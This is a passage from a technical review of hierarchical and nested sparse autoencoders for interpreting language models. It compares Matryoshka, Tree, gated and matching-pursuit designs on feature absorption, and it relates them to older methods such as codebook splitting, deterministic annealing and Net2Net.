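The errors of longer prefixes bring back the incentive to absorb. Shielding the front latents from those errors would remove this incentive, but in the example it would also return *a* to 0.43. Bussmann and colleagues tried this on a real model by blocking the gradients from longer prefixes to earlier latents. Absorption fell when few latents were active, but the SAE did worse on several other tests. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which announces a set of public SAEs, gives the same reason for leaving the gradients in place: in toy models, hedging and absorption pull the encoder in opposite directions,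 so a little of one offsets the other.

Freezing a dictionary's old latents while adding new ones blocks the same gradients. This would protect the general latents from absorption but would probably leave them permanently mixed with their children.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

For their main test, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and the five prefixes listed above, using 500 million tokens of activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They compared these with six other kinds of SAE that had seen the same data in the same order. With an L0 of 40, the results against an ordinary BatchTopK SAE were:

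| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Somewhat worse reconstruction is expected, since the nested loss discourages absorption, but this may matter little in practice. When the researchers fed the reconstructed activations back into Gemma, its predictions worsened about as much as with the BatchTopK SAE, at least when more latents were active.

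The general latents were also more useful. One test starts with a classifier that has learned to guess someone's profession partly from their gender, then removes the latents for gender. If those latents represent gender and little else, the classifier should get better at judging profession. Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test and on a similar one for removing a single concept without disturbing others.

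As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other kinds of SAE often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided the loss of general latents that usually comes with a large dictionary.

On the TinyStories model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents keeps the female-words latent that an ordinary SAE of the same size loses. That latent covers "Lily" and "Sue", and each name also has its own latent.

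The absorption rate is limited evidence because it covers only features for a word's first letter. On models trained to play board games, where the correct features are known from the board state, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did slightly worse when many latents were active. Their latents also still share a lot of information. A second, smaller SAE trained on the latents' directions, following Leask and colleagues, explained 42% of the variance in those directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

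The choice of prefixes involves a trade-off. Using three groups instead of five improved Gemma's predictions from the reconstructed activations but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made those predictions considerably worse and the latents considerably harder for a language model to describe. Weighting each error in proportion to the number of new latents also improved the predictions but made the features worse.

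A prefix isn't quite as good as a small SAE trained at that size, either. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents, each prefix explained less variance than an ordinary SAE of the prefix's size with similar sparsity. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that about two-thirds of the active latents were among the first 2,304. A language model could describe latents in the early groups slightly better than those of an ordinary SAE, and latents in the later groups slightly worse, but the differences were small enough to be noise.

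### Public dictionaries

Several large public releases now use nested training. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Its dictionaries have 32,768 latents. Their first prefixes, of 128 and 512 latents, are much smaller than those of Bussmann and colleagues, and were chosen to make it easier to study which features the SAE places first.

The largest release is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, December 2025). It includes SAEs with up to about a million latents for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that training used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption. According to the technical paper, whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting is still an open problem.

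In May 2026, Decode Research released Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 4, which are hosted on Neuronpedia (2026), a site for browsing latents. *Gemma 4 SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) includes one with about 131,000 latents for the 31-billion-parameter model. The SAEs for a smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, have just three prefixes, of 2,048, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)* reports that these SAEs failed badly on the chat version of that model, but that further training from the existing weights brought variance explained to between 81% and 87%.

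Not all SAEs use nesting. For example, Alibaba Cloud (2026) announced Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for its Qwen models, in April. Qwen's model card for one of these models describes a TopK SAE with 131,072 latents.

Gemma Scope 2 also used prefixes to build new dictionaries from old ones. Training an SAE that reads several layers at once takes a lot of compute, so the team initialized theirs with prefixes of latents from finished single-layer SAEs. At first, this method picked nearly the same latent from several layers. To fix this, they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they kept, excluded its closest match in later layers. The latents' directions changed during further training but stayed fairly similar to where they began. This shows that latents from a finished SAE can be a good starting point for a larger one, although the method doesn't grow features from coarse to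 fine.

### Nesting the number of active latents

Another kind of nesting keeps the whole dictionary available and varies how many latents may be active. For several values of *k*, the SAE reconstructs the input from its *k* strongest latents, and the loss combines the reconstruction errors. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this method to study CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. HierarchicalTopK, also from 2025, applies it to Gemma 2 2B.

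The aim is to train one SAE that works well at many levels of sparsity. Latents are ordered by how strongly they fire, so their order changes from one input to the next. The "animal" latent might come first on one word and third on another, so the order doesn't permanently mark any latent as general or specific.

This loss also gives no obvious protection against absorption. In the "robin" example, the activation is the sum of equally strong directions for organism, animal and bird. If each direction has its own latent, the squared error is 2 when one active latent is allowed, 1 when two are allowed, and 0 when three are allowed. A single latent for the whole sum gives zero error in all three cases. Nesting the number of active latents can therefore strengthen the incentive to merge a parent with its children, whereas nesting the dictionary weakens it.

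### Cutting a large dictionary down

The opposite of growing a dictionary is to train a large one and then remove latents. Peter and Søgaard compared this approach with nested training. They wanted an SAE, which they call a progressive coder, whose first *G* latents reconstruct the input well for any *G*, so that a user can choose how much computation to use.

Their low-compute method starts with an ordinary TopK SAE. The order of its latents is arbitrary, so sorting them doesn't change the output. They sorted the latents by average squared strength and kept only the first *G*. This works because a few latents are much stronger and more frequently active than the rest. In SAEs with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, both strength and frequency fell roughly as a power law, with an even steeper drop among the rarest latents.

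They tested both methods on Gemma 2 2B, training SAEs with dictionary sizes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 on 50 million tokens each. The nested SAE reconstructed activations better than the sorted one at every size. But when the sorted SAE was cut to a smaller size, it roughly matched an SAE trained at that size from the start, which suggests that someone who needs several sizes could train just the largest.

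This worked less well for deeper cuts. When cut to about 16,000 latents, the SAE that started with 65,536 did worse than the one that started with 32,768. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting. Cutting can keep the most important latents, but it can't recover a general latent like "animal" that training has already split into narrower ones.

The sorted SAE had one advantage over the nested SAE, which was that a language model could better predict the strengths of its latents from written descriptions. The nested SAE did worse because of its later groups. The average correlation between predicted and actual strengths was 0.74 for its innermost group and 0.57 for its outermost. This fits the weaker pattern that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda saw. Later latents might be harder to describe if they partly correct for what earlier ones add, as the bird latent does for "fish".

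### When is a separate child latent worth its cost?

A sparsity penalty can also remove the fine features from a hierarchy. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when representing a family of features with its parent alone gives a lower loss. They call this absorption, but Chanin uses the term for nearly the opposite, where specific latents take over from a general one.

In their model, each child is the parent's direction *v* plus its own perpendicular vector of length α. When *k* children are active at once, the activation is their sum. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent.

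With one latent per child, the reconstruction is exact and the cost is λ*k*. With only the parent latent, the SAE pays λ once but misses each child's own part, so the cost is α²*k* + λ. The parent alone is cheaper when

λ > α²*k* / (*k* − 1)

If α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. Sharing one latent saves more when more children are active.

Suppose the first prefix of a nested SAE has a single latent that points exactly along the parent. The SAE already uses this latent, so the remaining choice is whether to add one for each child's own part. Each addition reduces the error by α² but adds λ to the loss, so the SAE drops the children when λ > α², however many are active. With two active children and λ = 0.4, an ordinary SAE would keep the children, because its loss would be 0.8 with the two child latents and 0.9 with the parent alone. The nested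 SAE would drop them, because adding both to the parent raises its loss from 0.9 to 1.2. By this calculation, nesting protects general features but can lose specific ones that an ordinary SAE would keep.

The nested result depends on the first latent matching the parent, which Zhang and colleagues assume but don't derive. The best single latent points partly toward the children, for the same reason that hedging occurs. In their model, its cosine similarity to the parent is 1/√(1 + α²/*K*) for *K* children. This is 0.98 for eight children with α² = 0.25, so the assumption is nearly right there, but only 0.82 for two children with α² = 1.

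The ordinary threshold also exists only when at least two children are active together, but a single word is rarely both a bird and a fish. When only one child is active, using its latent gives a loss of λ, while using the parent latent alone gives λ + α². The parent's loss is always higher, so the formula gives no threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested the ordinary threshold in simulations, and it predicted the switch to within about 5% in all 30 settings. Those simulations compared the costs of the two codes directly, so they mostly checked the algebra. When the team trained TopK SAEs on the same kind of data, the results came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings.

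The evidence from a language model is weaker. In SAEs on Pythia-160M, families of WordNet concepts with a lower predicted threshold tended to have latents closer to the parent than to the children. On held-out families, the correlations were −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another. However, the team's preregistered test required a correlation of −0.6 or below and gave +0.41. They developed the successful measure afterwards. These were also ordinary TopK SAEs, so the result is little evidence about the nested threshold.

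### An order without parents

A Matryoshka SAE ranks its latents but doesn't connect them. Suppose the first prefix contains "animal" and "plant", and the next group adds "bird", "fish", "tree" and "flower". The SAE doesn't record that "bird" belongs under "animal". Reordering the latents within a group doesn't change the loss, so an SAE with five fixed prefixes has only five levels, however many latents it contains.

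A researcher still has to compare when latents fire to find a latent's parent, which can produce false matches like the time latent that appeared to be the parent of "Republican". But because there are no explicit links between latents, one like "Einstein" can build on several general latents at once.

A latent's position also reflects how much it reduces the error, which is only loosely related to how general it is. A feature present on a fraction *p* of inputs, with a direction of length *r*, accounts for about *pr*² of the squared error. A parent present on 30% of inputs with length 2 accounts for 1.2, and a child present on 15% with length 4 accounts for 2.4, so the child could take the earlier place and absorb the parent despite the nesting.

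For the same reason, common features tend to come first. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* predicts that the first 128 latents will hold the most frequent features, and gives the example of one that fires rather noisily on prepositions and similar words. That latent is general in that it applies to many inputs, but it isn't a broad category that later latents divide up.

Finally, the researcher chooses the levels in advance, and the same levels apply to every subject. "Organism", "animal" and "bird" might all be common enough to fit in the first 2,048 latents, while a rare subject such as minerals might have all its latents, from the broadest to the narrowest, in the last group. In either case, nested training would not protect the general latents from the specific ones in the same group.

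## How can a tree of features be built and revised during training?

An SAE can store a parent for each latent and use these parent links during training. In the simplest design, the links never change, and the latents learn features that fit their positions in the tree. Other designs move latents to new parents every few thousand steps as the features develop.

A stored link between a parent and a child feature can work in two ways. It can be a gate, so that "bird" fires only when "animal" does and the two directions add up to a description of the bird. Or "animal" and "bird" can belong to separate dictionaries that each describe the whole input, and the link pulls the parent's output toward that of its children. Either way, the researcher chooses the number of latents and levels before training, so training can revise the tree but can't add latents or levels to it.

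### A small dictionary inside each latent

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues give every general latent a small SAE of its own. An activation passes through it like this:

1. An ordinary TopK SAE picks the 32 strongest top-level latents, such as "animal", and adds up their directions.
2. For each of these latents, a separate matrix maps the activation to a space of only 4 or 8 dimensions.
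3. In that space, a small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents keeps the single strongest one, such as "bird".
4. A second matrix maps the sublatent's direction back to full size, and the result joins the reconstruction.

The loss is the squared error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the squared error of the top level alone. Without the extra term, a top-level latent could merely turn its sublatents on and off.

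The small spaces reflect earlier findings about language models, in which the direction for "corgi" is roughly the direction for "dog" plus a part that sets corgis apart from other dogs. Allowing only one active sublatent at a time suits breeds, since a corgi is never also a greyhound. It suits other families less well. Under "person", for example, the sublatents for "doctor" and "woman" could not both be active for a woman who is a doctor.

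The gate saves a lot of computation because only 32 of the small SAEs run on each token. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, so an encoder with 16,384 latents needs about 38 million multiplications per token. With 16 sublatents per latent in 4 dimensions, the 32 small SAEs add only about 0.6 million. A flat encoder with the same total of 262,144 sublatents would need more than 600 million. Storage increases proportionally more than computation because each top-level latent needs its own pair of matrices, which gives the whole SAE about five times as many weights as its top level.

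Muchane and colleagues trained their SAE on a billion Gemma 2 2B activations from multilingual Wikipedia text. With 64 sublatents per latent, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE that took four times as much computation. Their SAE also showed less absorption of first-letter features, and absorption rose more slowly as the dictionary got larger.

The top-level latents also depended somewhat less on language. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary SAE.

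Some of the learned families look sensible. A "marriage" latent has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage, and a "Bay Area" latent has one for Stanford. Stanford is in the Bay Area but isn't a kind of Bay Area, so a sublatent isn't always a more specific version of its parent concept. Many sublatents may also contribute little, since the chosen sublatent was usually only weakly active when the researchers applied the method to Gemma's unembedding.

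Every top-level latent gets the same number of sublatents, regardless of how varied its subject is. "Animal" and "Tuesday" would each get 16, and spare sublatents under "Tuesday" can't move to "animal".

In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) apply the same architecture to image classifiers. They first train a model to recognize coarse concepts that people have labeled, such as "contains fruit". The model represents each concept with 16 numbers. They then use a HiSAE to look for unlabeled concepts in these numbers at two finer levels, such as "apple" and "red apple". The HiSAE has 4,096 top-level latents with 512 sublatents each, and it allows 32 active latents with 16 active sublatents each. Because 16 well-chosen directions are enough to reconstruct any list of 16 numbers exactly, these limits are so loose that sparsity does little to make the latents match real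 concepts.

The main test used artificial pictures of kitchens with several varieties of apple, potato and pepper. HiSAE discovered concepts that matched most of the varieties. A new classifier trained on the discovered concepts scored 0.80 on ingredients and 0.79 on varieties, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These averages leave out any discovered concept that didn't match a known one, so they overstate how reliable the tree is. Hill and colleagues note that HiSAE could add deeper levels, but they tested only these two discovered levels.

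### Tying parents to their children

In HSAE, the links between parent and child latents can change during training. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train four SAEs at the same time on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each SAE must reconstruct the whole input on its own, using about 50 active latents. A latent can have at most one parent, which belongs to the next smaller SAE.

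The link affects training through an extra loss. Write *f*ᵢ(*x*) for a parent's output, meaning its strength times its direction, and *f*ⱼ(*x*) for the output of each child. The loss for that family is

0.01 × ‖*f*ᵢ(*x*) − Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*)‖²

A parent should therefore equal the sum of its children. In a gated design, the "bird" latent only adds what the "animal" latent leaves out, but here the larger SAE reconstructs its input without the "animal" latent, so the "bird" latent must also include the animal direction.

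A parent with several distinct children can't satisfy this loss exactly, because it has only one direction. Suppose one child outputs animal plus bird, or (1, 1, 0), and the other outputs animal plus fish, or (1, 0, 1), equally often. A pure "animal" parent, (1, 0, 0), has a squared error of 1 against each child's output, while a parent along (1, 0.5, 0.5) has an error of only 0.5. The loss therefore favors the same kind of mixed parent that hedging produces.

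Luo and colleagues also use random swapping. While computing each reconstruction, they replace about 5% of the latents with the sums of their children. If the children are a poor substitute, the error rises, which gives training another reason to bring the two into line. (The formula printed in the paper keeps the parent 5% of the time, the reverse of what the text describes.)

Every 5,000 steps, each latent gets a new parent, which is the latent in the next smaller SAE whose encoder weights are most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. One pass over the 100 million training activations, in batches of 1,024, includes about 19 of these updates. Because each SAE has twice as many latents as the one before it and 20% of them have no parent, a parent has only 1.6 children on average.

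As a comparison, Luo and colleagues trained four separate SAEs and linked their latents afterwards by the same rule. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, near the middle of the model, the results were:

| Measure | Separate SAEs | HSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Parent active when its child is | 66% | 77% |
| Child active when its parent is | 34% | 43% |
| Mismatched parents per input | 36.1 | 21.3 |

The bottom row shows the number of wrong predictions if we assume a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is. Twenty-one mistakes is still a lot when only about 50 latents are active. With no gate to prevent it, a child fires without its parent almost a quarter of the time.

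Two other layers of Gemma gave similar figures. In Qwen3 4B, however, an HSAE parent was active only 35% of the time when its child was, compared with 31% for the separate SAEs. Most of HSAE's links in that model don't behave like parent-child relations.

HSAE reconstructed activations about as well as the separate SAEs. In the largest dictionary, it also cut the first-letter absorption score from 0.16 to 0.08. Luo and colleagues weren't trying to reduce absorption, and their experiments don't isolate which part of the method reduced it.

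They did test what each part contributes to the match between parents and children:

| Version | Mismatched parents per input |
|---|---|
| Full HSAE | 21.3 |
| No random swapping | 22.2 |
| At most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| Every latent must have a parent | 24.0 |
| Links fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| No parent-child loss | 29.7 |
| Separate SAEs | 36.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from the parent-child loss. A tree that stops changing early in training still achieves about four-fifths of the total improvement over separate SAEs, so revising the links helps, but much less than having them. Choosing parents by similarity of encoder weights, by similarity of directions, or by how often two latents fire together worked about equally well.

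The result for the version where every latent has a parent is harder to interpret, because leaving out the weakest 20% of links would probably reduce the number of mismatches even if the latents were identical.

### Moving dead latents to new parents

Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE combines a gate with a loss at every level. The four-level version has 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 latents at successive levels. A latent's parent can be at any earlier level, or it can be an imaginary root that is always active, so some branches can be deeper than others. The gate sets a latent to zero if its parent is inactive and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The loss sums the squared errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

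The gate makes full absorption impossible, because "bird" can't fire unless "animal" does. Partial absorption is still possible. "Animal" might fire on a bird at a strength of only 0.1, which would open the gate and let the "bird" direction supply the missing 0.9 of "animal". The loss discourages this by penalizing the first level's squared error, which on a bird would rise from 1 to 1.81 if the two directions are perpendicular and have length one.

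In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that both kinds of absorption matter in practice for SAEs trained on images.

A gate can also keep a latent from learning a useful feature. If a latent that could learn "trout" starts out under "plant", it stays off whenever the text mentions a trout, and gradient descent can't move it because the link to its parent isn't a weight. Cao and colleagues therefore reassign dead latents during training. For each possible parent, they add up the reconstruction error on the inputs that activate it and divide the total by its number of children. The result, called the payoff, roughly measures how much training signal each child would get. They aim to make the lowest payoff as high as possible.

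A greedy rule does this by placing one child at a time with the parent that offers the highest payoff after accepting it. Suppose the accumulated errors are 6 for "animal", 4 for "plant" and 1 for "mineral", and there are five children to place:

| Child | Payoff under "animal" | Payoff under "plant" | Payoff under "mineral" | Placed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 4 | 1 | Animal |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 1 | Plant |
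| Third | 3 | 2 | 1 | Animal |
| Fourth | 2 | 2 | 1 | Animal |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | Plant |

"Animal" gets three children, "plant" gets two and "mineral" gets none. The lowest payoff is 2, and giving "mineral" one child would reduce it to 1. These child counts are targets. Only dead latents move, and they go to parents with fewer live children than their target.

The rule gives children to latents with high total error, which don't necessarily represent concepts with natural subtypes. Each input's error counts toward every latent active on it, so latents that fire often accumulate large totals. With the same average error per input, a meaningless latent that fires on 20% of tokens would accumulate 200 times as much error as a clear one that fires on 0.1%. Cao and colleagues exclude parents that fire less than once per 50,000 tokens but set no upper limit on how often a parent can fire.

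The first reassignment comes after 3,000 steps, and later ones come at longer intervals of up to 10,000 steps. A latent counts as dead after about 2,000 steps without firing. Halfway through training, any latents that are still dead move to the root, where no gate restricts them.

To test the reassignment rule, Cao and colleagues trained a four-level Tree SAE with and without it. With the rule, almost no latents at any level were dead from about step 40,000 onward, whereas 8% of third-level latents remained dead without it. They still list dead latents as a weakness of the design. One likely reason is that this test used the auxiliary loss for dead latents at every level, while the main experiments used it only at the first. Restricting the loss to the first level improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

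The main experiments used SAEs with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and less than TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed activations better than both, whereas Matryoshka SAEs usually give up some reconstruction to keep their general latents. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than Matryoshka SAEs, but with about 49,000 the two were roughly equal.

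Cao and colleagues set the number of active latents at each level of these Tree SAEs by copying the numbers they measured in the groups of a trained Matryoshka SAE. For a total of 32, the four levels had 21, 5, 4 and 2 active latents. This keeps the comparison fair, but anyone without a trained Matryoshka SAE would have to set these limits some other way.

Giving each latent a single parent also matters more in a gated design. When Bussmann and colleagues hid all but the strongest parent of each latent, they only simplified a diagram, but in a Tree SAE the parent determines when a latent can fire. An "Einstein" latent under "science" can't fire on a passage about Einstein's childhood unless "science" fires too, even if "famous people" and "German" are active.

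### Levels without a stored tree

Latents can also form levels with no links at all, if the encoder picks them one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, build an SAE around matching pursuit, an older method for finding sparse codes. Its encoder works like this:

1. Start with the whole activation as the unexplained part, or residual.
2. Compare the residual with every latent's direction and pick the latent with the largest dot product.
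3. Use that dot product as the latent's strength, and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

Suppose the activation for a bird is 2 × animal + 1 × bird, and the two directions are perpendicular. Its dot products with them are 2 and 1, so the encoder picks "animal" first. Only the bird part remains, so the encoder picks "bird" next. The "bird" latent therefore only has to represent what "animal" doesn't.

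After each step, the residual is exactly perpendicular to the direction just picked. This encourages latents from different levels to be perpendicular, but latents that are alternatives at the same step, such as "bird" and "fish", can still overlap. The encoder picks latents by size rather than generality, so if the bird part of the activation were larger than the animal part, it would pick "bird" first.

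Costa and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. Ordinary SAEs showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but made siblings point partly away from one another, as the bird and fish latents did in the earlier calculation. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the overlaps between siblings, as long as the overlaps weren't too large.

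The results were less encouraging on the language model GPT-2 small. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations best but had more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs.

The way the encoder picks latents may explain this. A merged latent pointing along 2 × animal + 1 × bird has a dot product of about 2.24 with the bird's activation, so the encoder picks it over "animal" and accounts for the whole activation in one step. When an input has more features than the encoder has steps, merging frees a step for another feature. The artificial data may have been simple enough for the encoder to pick every feature separately.

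The number of steps can change after training, so a user could stop early for a rough description or continue for a more detailed one. Each further step leaves the error the same or lower, while a TopK SAE can get worse when it uses a different number of latents than it was trained with. But every step compares the residual with the entire dictionary, so 32 steps take about 32 times as many comparisons as one ordinary encoding, unless the implementation reuses earlier results.

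On activations from four image models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs did with the same number of active latents. But Costa and colleagues present it as a way to study hierarchical features, not as a generally better SAE.

### Building from the bottom up

Coarse latents can also be built from fine ones. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an ordinary SAE on activations from models that process images and text. A second SAE takes the first SAE's latent directions as inputs and reconstructs each from a few coarser directions. The latents for "Truck" and "Jeep" can then share a coarse direction for "vehicle".

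This resembles the second SAE that Leask and colleagues used to break down latents like "Einstein", but here the two SAEs train together. The second SAE's loss also pulls the fine directions toward combinations of shared coarse ones. A fine latent can have several parents, because the second SAE can use more than one coarse direction to reconstruct it.

Absorption may be less of a problem for this method. If the first SAE has one latent for animal plus bird and another for animal plus fish, both directions still include "animal", and the second SAE can find that shared component.

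A subject's frequency in the data should also matter less, because the second loss counts each fine latent at most once per batch, however many inputs activate it. Even if a subject like minerals is rare, it could get a coarse direction because many fine latents share that direction. But those fine latents have to exist first, and rare subjects often lack them.

### What would it take to add a level later?

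Training can change the links in some of these designs, but the researcher sets the total size and the number of levels in advance. A Tree SAE comes closest to growing, because moving a dead latent to a parent with high error is much like adding a new latent there. But only dead latents can move, so the tree's links change little once few latents are dead. A live "trout" latent that started under "animal" can't move to "fish" later.

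Adding new latents would remove that limit. They could start inactive, and the existing procedures for dead latents could then find parents for them and help them start firing. A new level would also need its own loss term and a cap on how many of its latents can be active.

To grow, Muchane and colleagues' SAE would need a small SAE behind each sublatent. If the new matrices that map back to full size started at zero, adding them would leave the output unchanged, so the growth would be function-preserving. Running the new SAEs would take little compute because only 32 sublatents are active at a time, but storing them would take a lot of memory. With 262,144 sublatents and 4-dimensional spaces, the new matrices alone would have about 4.8 billion parameters, more than Gemma 2 2B itself. It would make more sense to expand only some sublatents, perhaps those with the most accumulated error,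 as in Tree SAE's rule.

HSAE would need a fifth SAE, with 32,768 latents if the sizes kept doubling. This SAE has to reconstruct the whole input, so it can't start at zero. One option is to start it with two half-strength copies of every latent in the largest existing SAE. Each pair would add up to its parent, so the reconstruction would stay the same. But about 100 latents would be active instead of 50, and identical copies would receive identical updates. They would need small random differences before one could become "trout" and the other "salmon".

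A matching-pursuit SAE can gain new latents at any time, along with extra steps to use them. It has no links to update, but the new latents would not necessarily be finer than the old ones. The most natural way to extend SAE++ is to train a third SAE on the second one's directions, which would add a coarser level. Finer features would still have to come from a larger first SAE.

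## What has been learned from growing networks, codebooks and label sets in stages?

Growing models in stages is an old idea that often works. Splitting clusters during training can avoid poor solutions that a fixed set of clusters gets stuck in. Image classifiers that learn broad labels before narrow ones often end up slightly more accurate. The older methods also include rules for when and where to add a new part.

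These lessons only partly apply to sparse dictionaries. When a cluster of animals splits into birds and fish, the original cluster disappears, but a dictionary should keep its "animal" feature and add features for "bird" and "fish".

### Codebooks that split

A codebook summarizes a dataset with a smaller list of vectors, called codevectors, and represents each input by its nearest codevector alone. The usual training method, Lloyd's algorithm, assigns every input to its nearest codevector, moves each codevector to the average of its inputs, and repeats. The result depends heavily on where the codevectors start.

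*An Algorithm for Vector Quantizer Design* (Linde, Buzo and Gray, 1980) introduced a way to build larger codebooks from smaller ones. The method starts with one codevector, replaces it with two slightly different copies, and runs Lloyd's algorithm until they converge. It then splits every codevector again and repeats the process, doubling the size of the codebook each time.

This doubles every part of the codebook, whether or not it needs more detail. Later versions split more selectively. *On the splitting method for vector quantization codebook generation* (Franti, Kaukoranta and Nevalainen, 1997) compared such versions. The best one divided a cluster along its principal axis, the direction in which its members vary most, and reassigned nearby inputs after each split.

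The growing hierarchical self-organizing map, from the early 2000s, also lets different branches grow to different depths. A self-organizing map is a codebook laid out on a grid, in which neighboring codevectors move together. The growing version adds a row or column near the codevector with the largest error. If a codevector still represents its inputs badly, it gets its own map, trained only on those inputs. In a feature dictionary, "animal" could then have several levels below it and "Tuesday" none. The SAE of Muchane and colleagues instead gives every general latent the same number of sublatents.

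### Splitting as a temperature falls

Deterministic annealing, which Rose (1998) reviews in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, has a more principled rule for when to split. Each input belongs to every codevector to some degree. For an input *x* and a codevector *y*, the degree is proportional to

exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / *T*)

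Here *T* is called the temperature, by analogy with physics. At a very high temperature, every input belongs equally to every codevector, so all the codevectors sit at the average of the data. As the temperature approaches zero, each input belongs only to its nearest codevector, and the method becomes Lloyd's algorithm.

As the temperature falls, the codevectors separate in a series of sudden splits. For squared error, a cluster splits along its direction of greatest variance when the temperature drops below twice that variance.

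A small example shows why. Suppose half the inputs are at −2 and half at +2, so the variance is 4. Put two codevectors near the average, at −*a* and +*a*. After one update, the right-hand codevector moves to

2 tanh(4*a*/*T*) ≈ 8*a*/*T*

where the approximation holds for small *a*. If *T* is above 8, the new position is closer to the average than the old one, and the two codevectors merge again. If *T* is below 8, they move apart. They settle at about ±1.16 when *T* is 7 and at about ±1.92 when *T* is 4. The threshold of 8 is twice the variance, as the rule says.

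*K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez, 2026) proves the same threshold for the first split. Above the threshold, the solution with every codevector at the average is stable, and below it, moving two codevectors apart lowers the loss.

The organism tree splits from coarse to fine under this rule. Take the four items from before, with one property for each node of the tree, and make them equally common. The largest variance in the whole set is 0.75, along the contrast between animals and plants. The results are:

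| Temperature | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | All four items together |
| 1.5 to 0.94 | Animals, plants |
| Below 0.94 | Bird, fish, tree, flower |

If the animal and plant clusters were completely separate, the lower threshold would be 1, twice the variance of 0.5 between birds and fish. The actual threshold is slightly below 1 because the clusters still overlap at that temperature.

The deep linear network learned these contrasts in the same order because the strength of a mode determined how fast it grew. Here, the order comes from the temperature, which sets how much variation one cluster may contain, and doesn't depend on learning speed. A rare group has a harder time getting its own codevector, but once it has one, the temperature at which it divides depends on how much its members vary, not on how many there are.

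In practice, Rose keeps two codevectors at each location and nudges them apart at every update. They merge again each time until the temperature falls to the critical value. An alternative is to calculate the critical temperature and add a codevector only when the cluster reaches it. *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering* (2021) uses the nudging method in a codebook that grows as the temperature falls.

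Deterministic annealing can find better solutions than starting at full size. Rose reports 25 runs of a standard method from random starting points, on data from six overlapping groups. The best run had a mean squared error of 6.4, and 80% of the runs got stuck at 12.5. Deterministic annealing reached 5.7 regardless of the starting point. In experiments by Felix Arredondo and colleagues, annealing removed the dependence on the starting point for all but one of sixteen datasets.

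Rose also describes a sign that splitting has gone far enough. In another example, the data had six groups, all with the same spread in every direction, and the codebook grew from one cluster to six as the temperature fell. When the temperature reached the level set by the spread within each group, the clusters broke into many pieces at once, because no direction was better to split along than any other. *Cascade of Phase Transitions for Multi-Scale Clustering* (2020) uses a related test to tell when codevectors have started to describe random variation within a real group. It compares each cluster's largest variance with the variance that the current temperature allows.

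Most real groups are less tidy. A continuous curve, like the curve of years that Bhalla and colleagues studied in Llama, has no natural smallest group, so lowering the temperature would keep dividing it into shorter arcs.

### Adding units to a neural network

A network can gain units in a layer without disturbing what it has already learned. For example, a unit with an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 0.8 contributes 2.4 to the next layer. If we copy the unit, including its incoming weights, and give the original and the copy outgoing weights of 0.4 each, then each contributes 1.2 and the total is still 2.4. The total also stays the same for every other input.

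Net2Net, a method from 2015, is the simplest case of function-preserving growth. It turns a trained network into a wider one that computes the same function.

Exact copies are useless on their own, however. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights depends on the input, the outgoing weights and the error, and the gradient for its outgoing weights depends on its activation and the error. All of these are the same for both copies, so each training step changes both identically and they keep acting as one unit. A small random difference between them lets them diverge.

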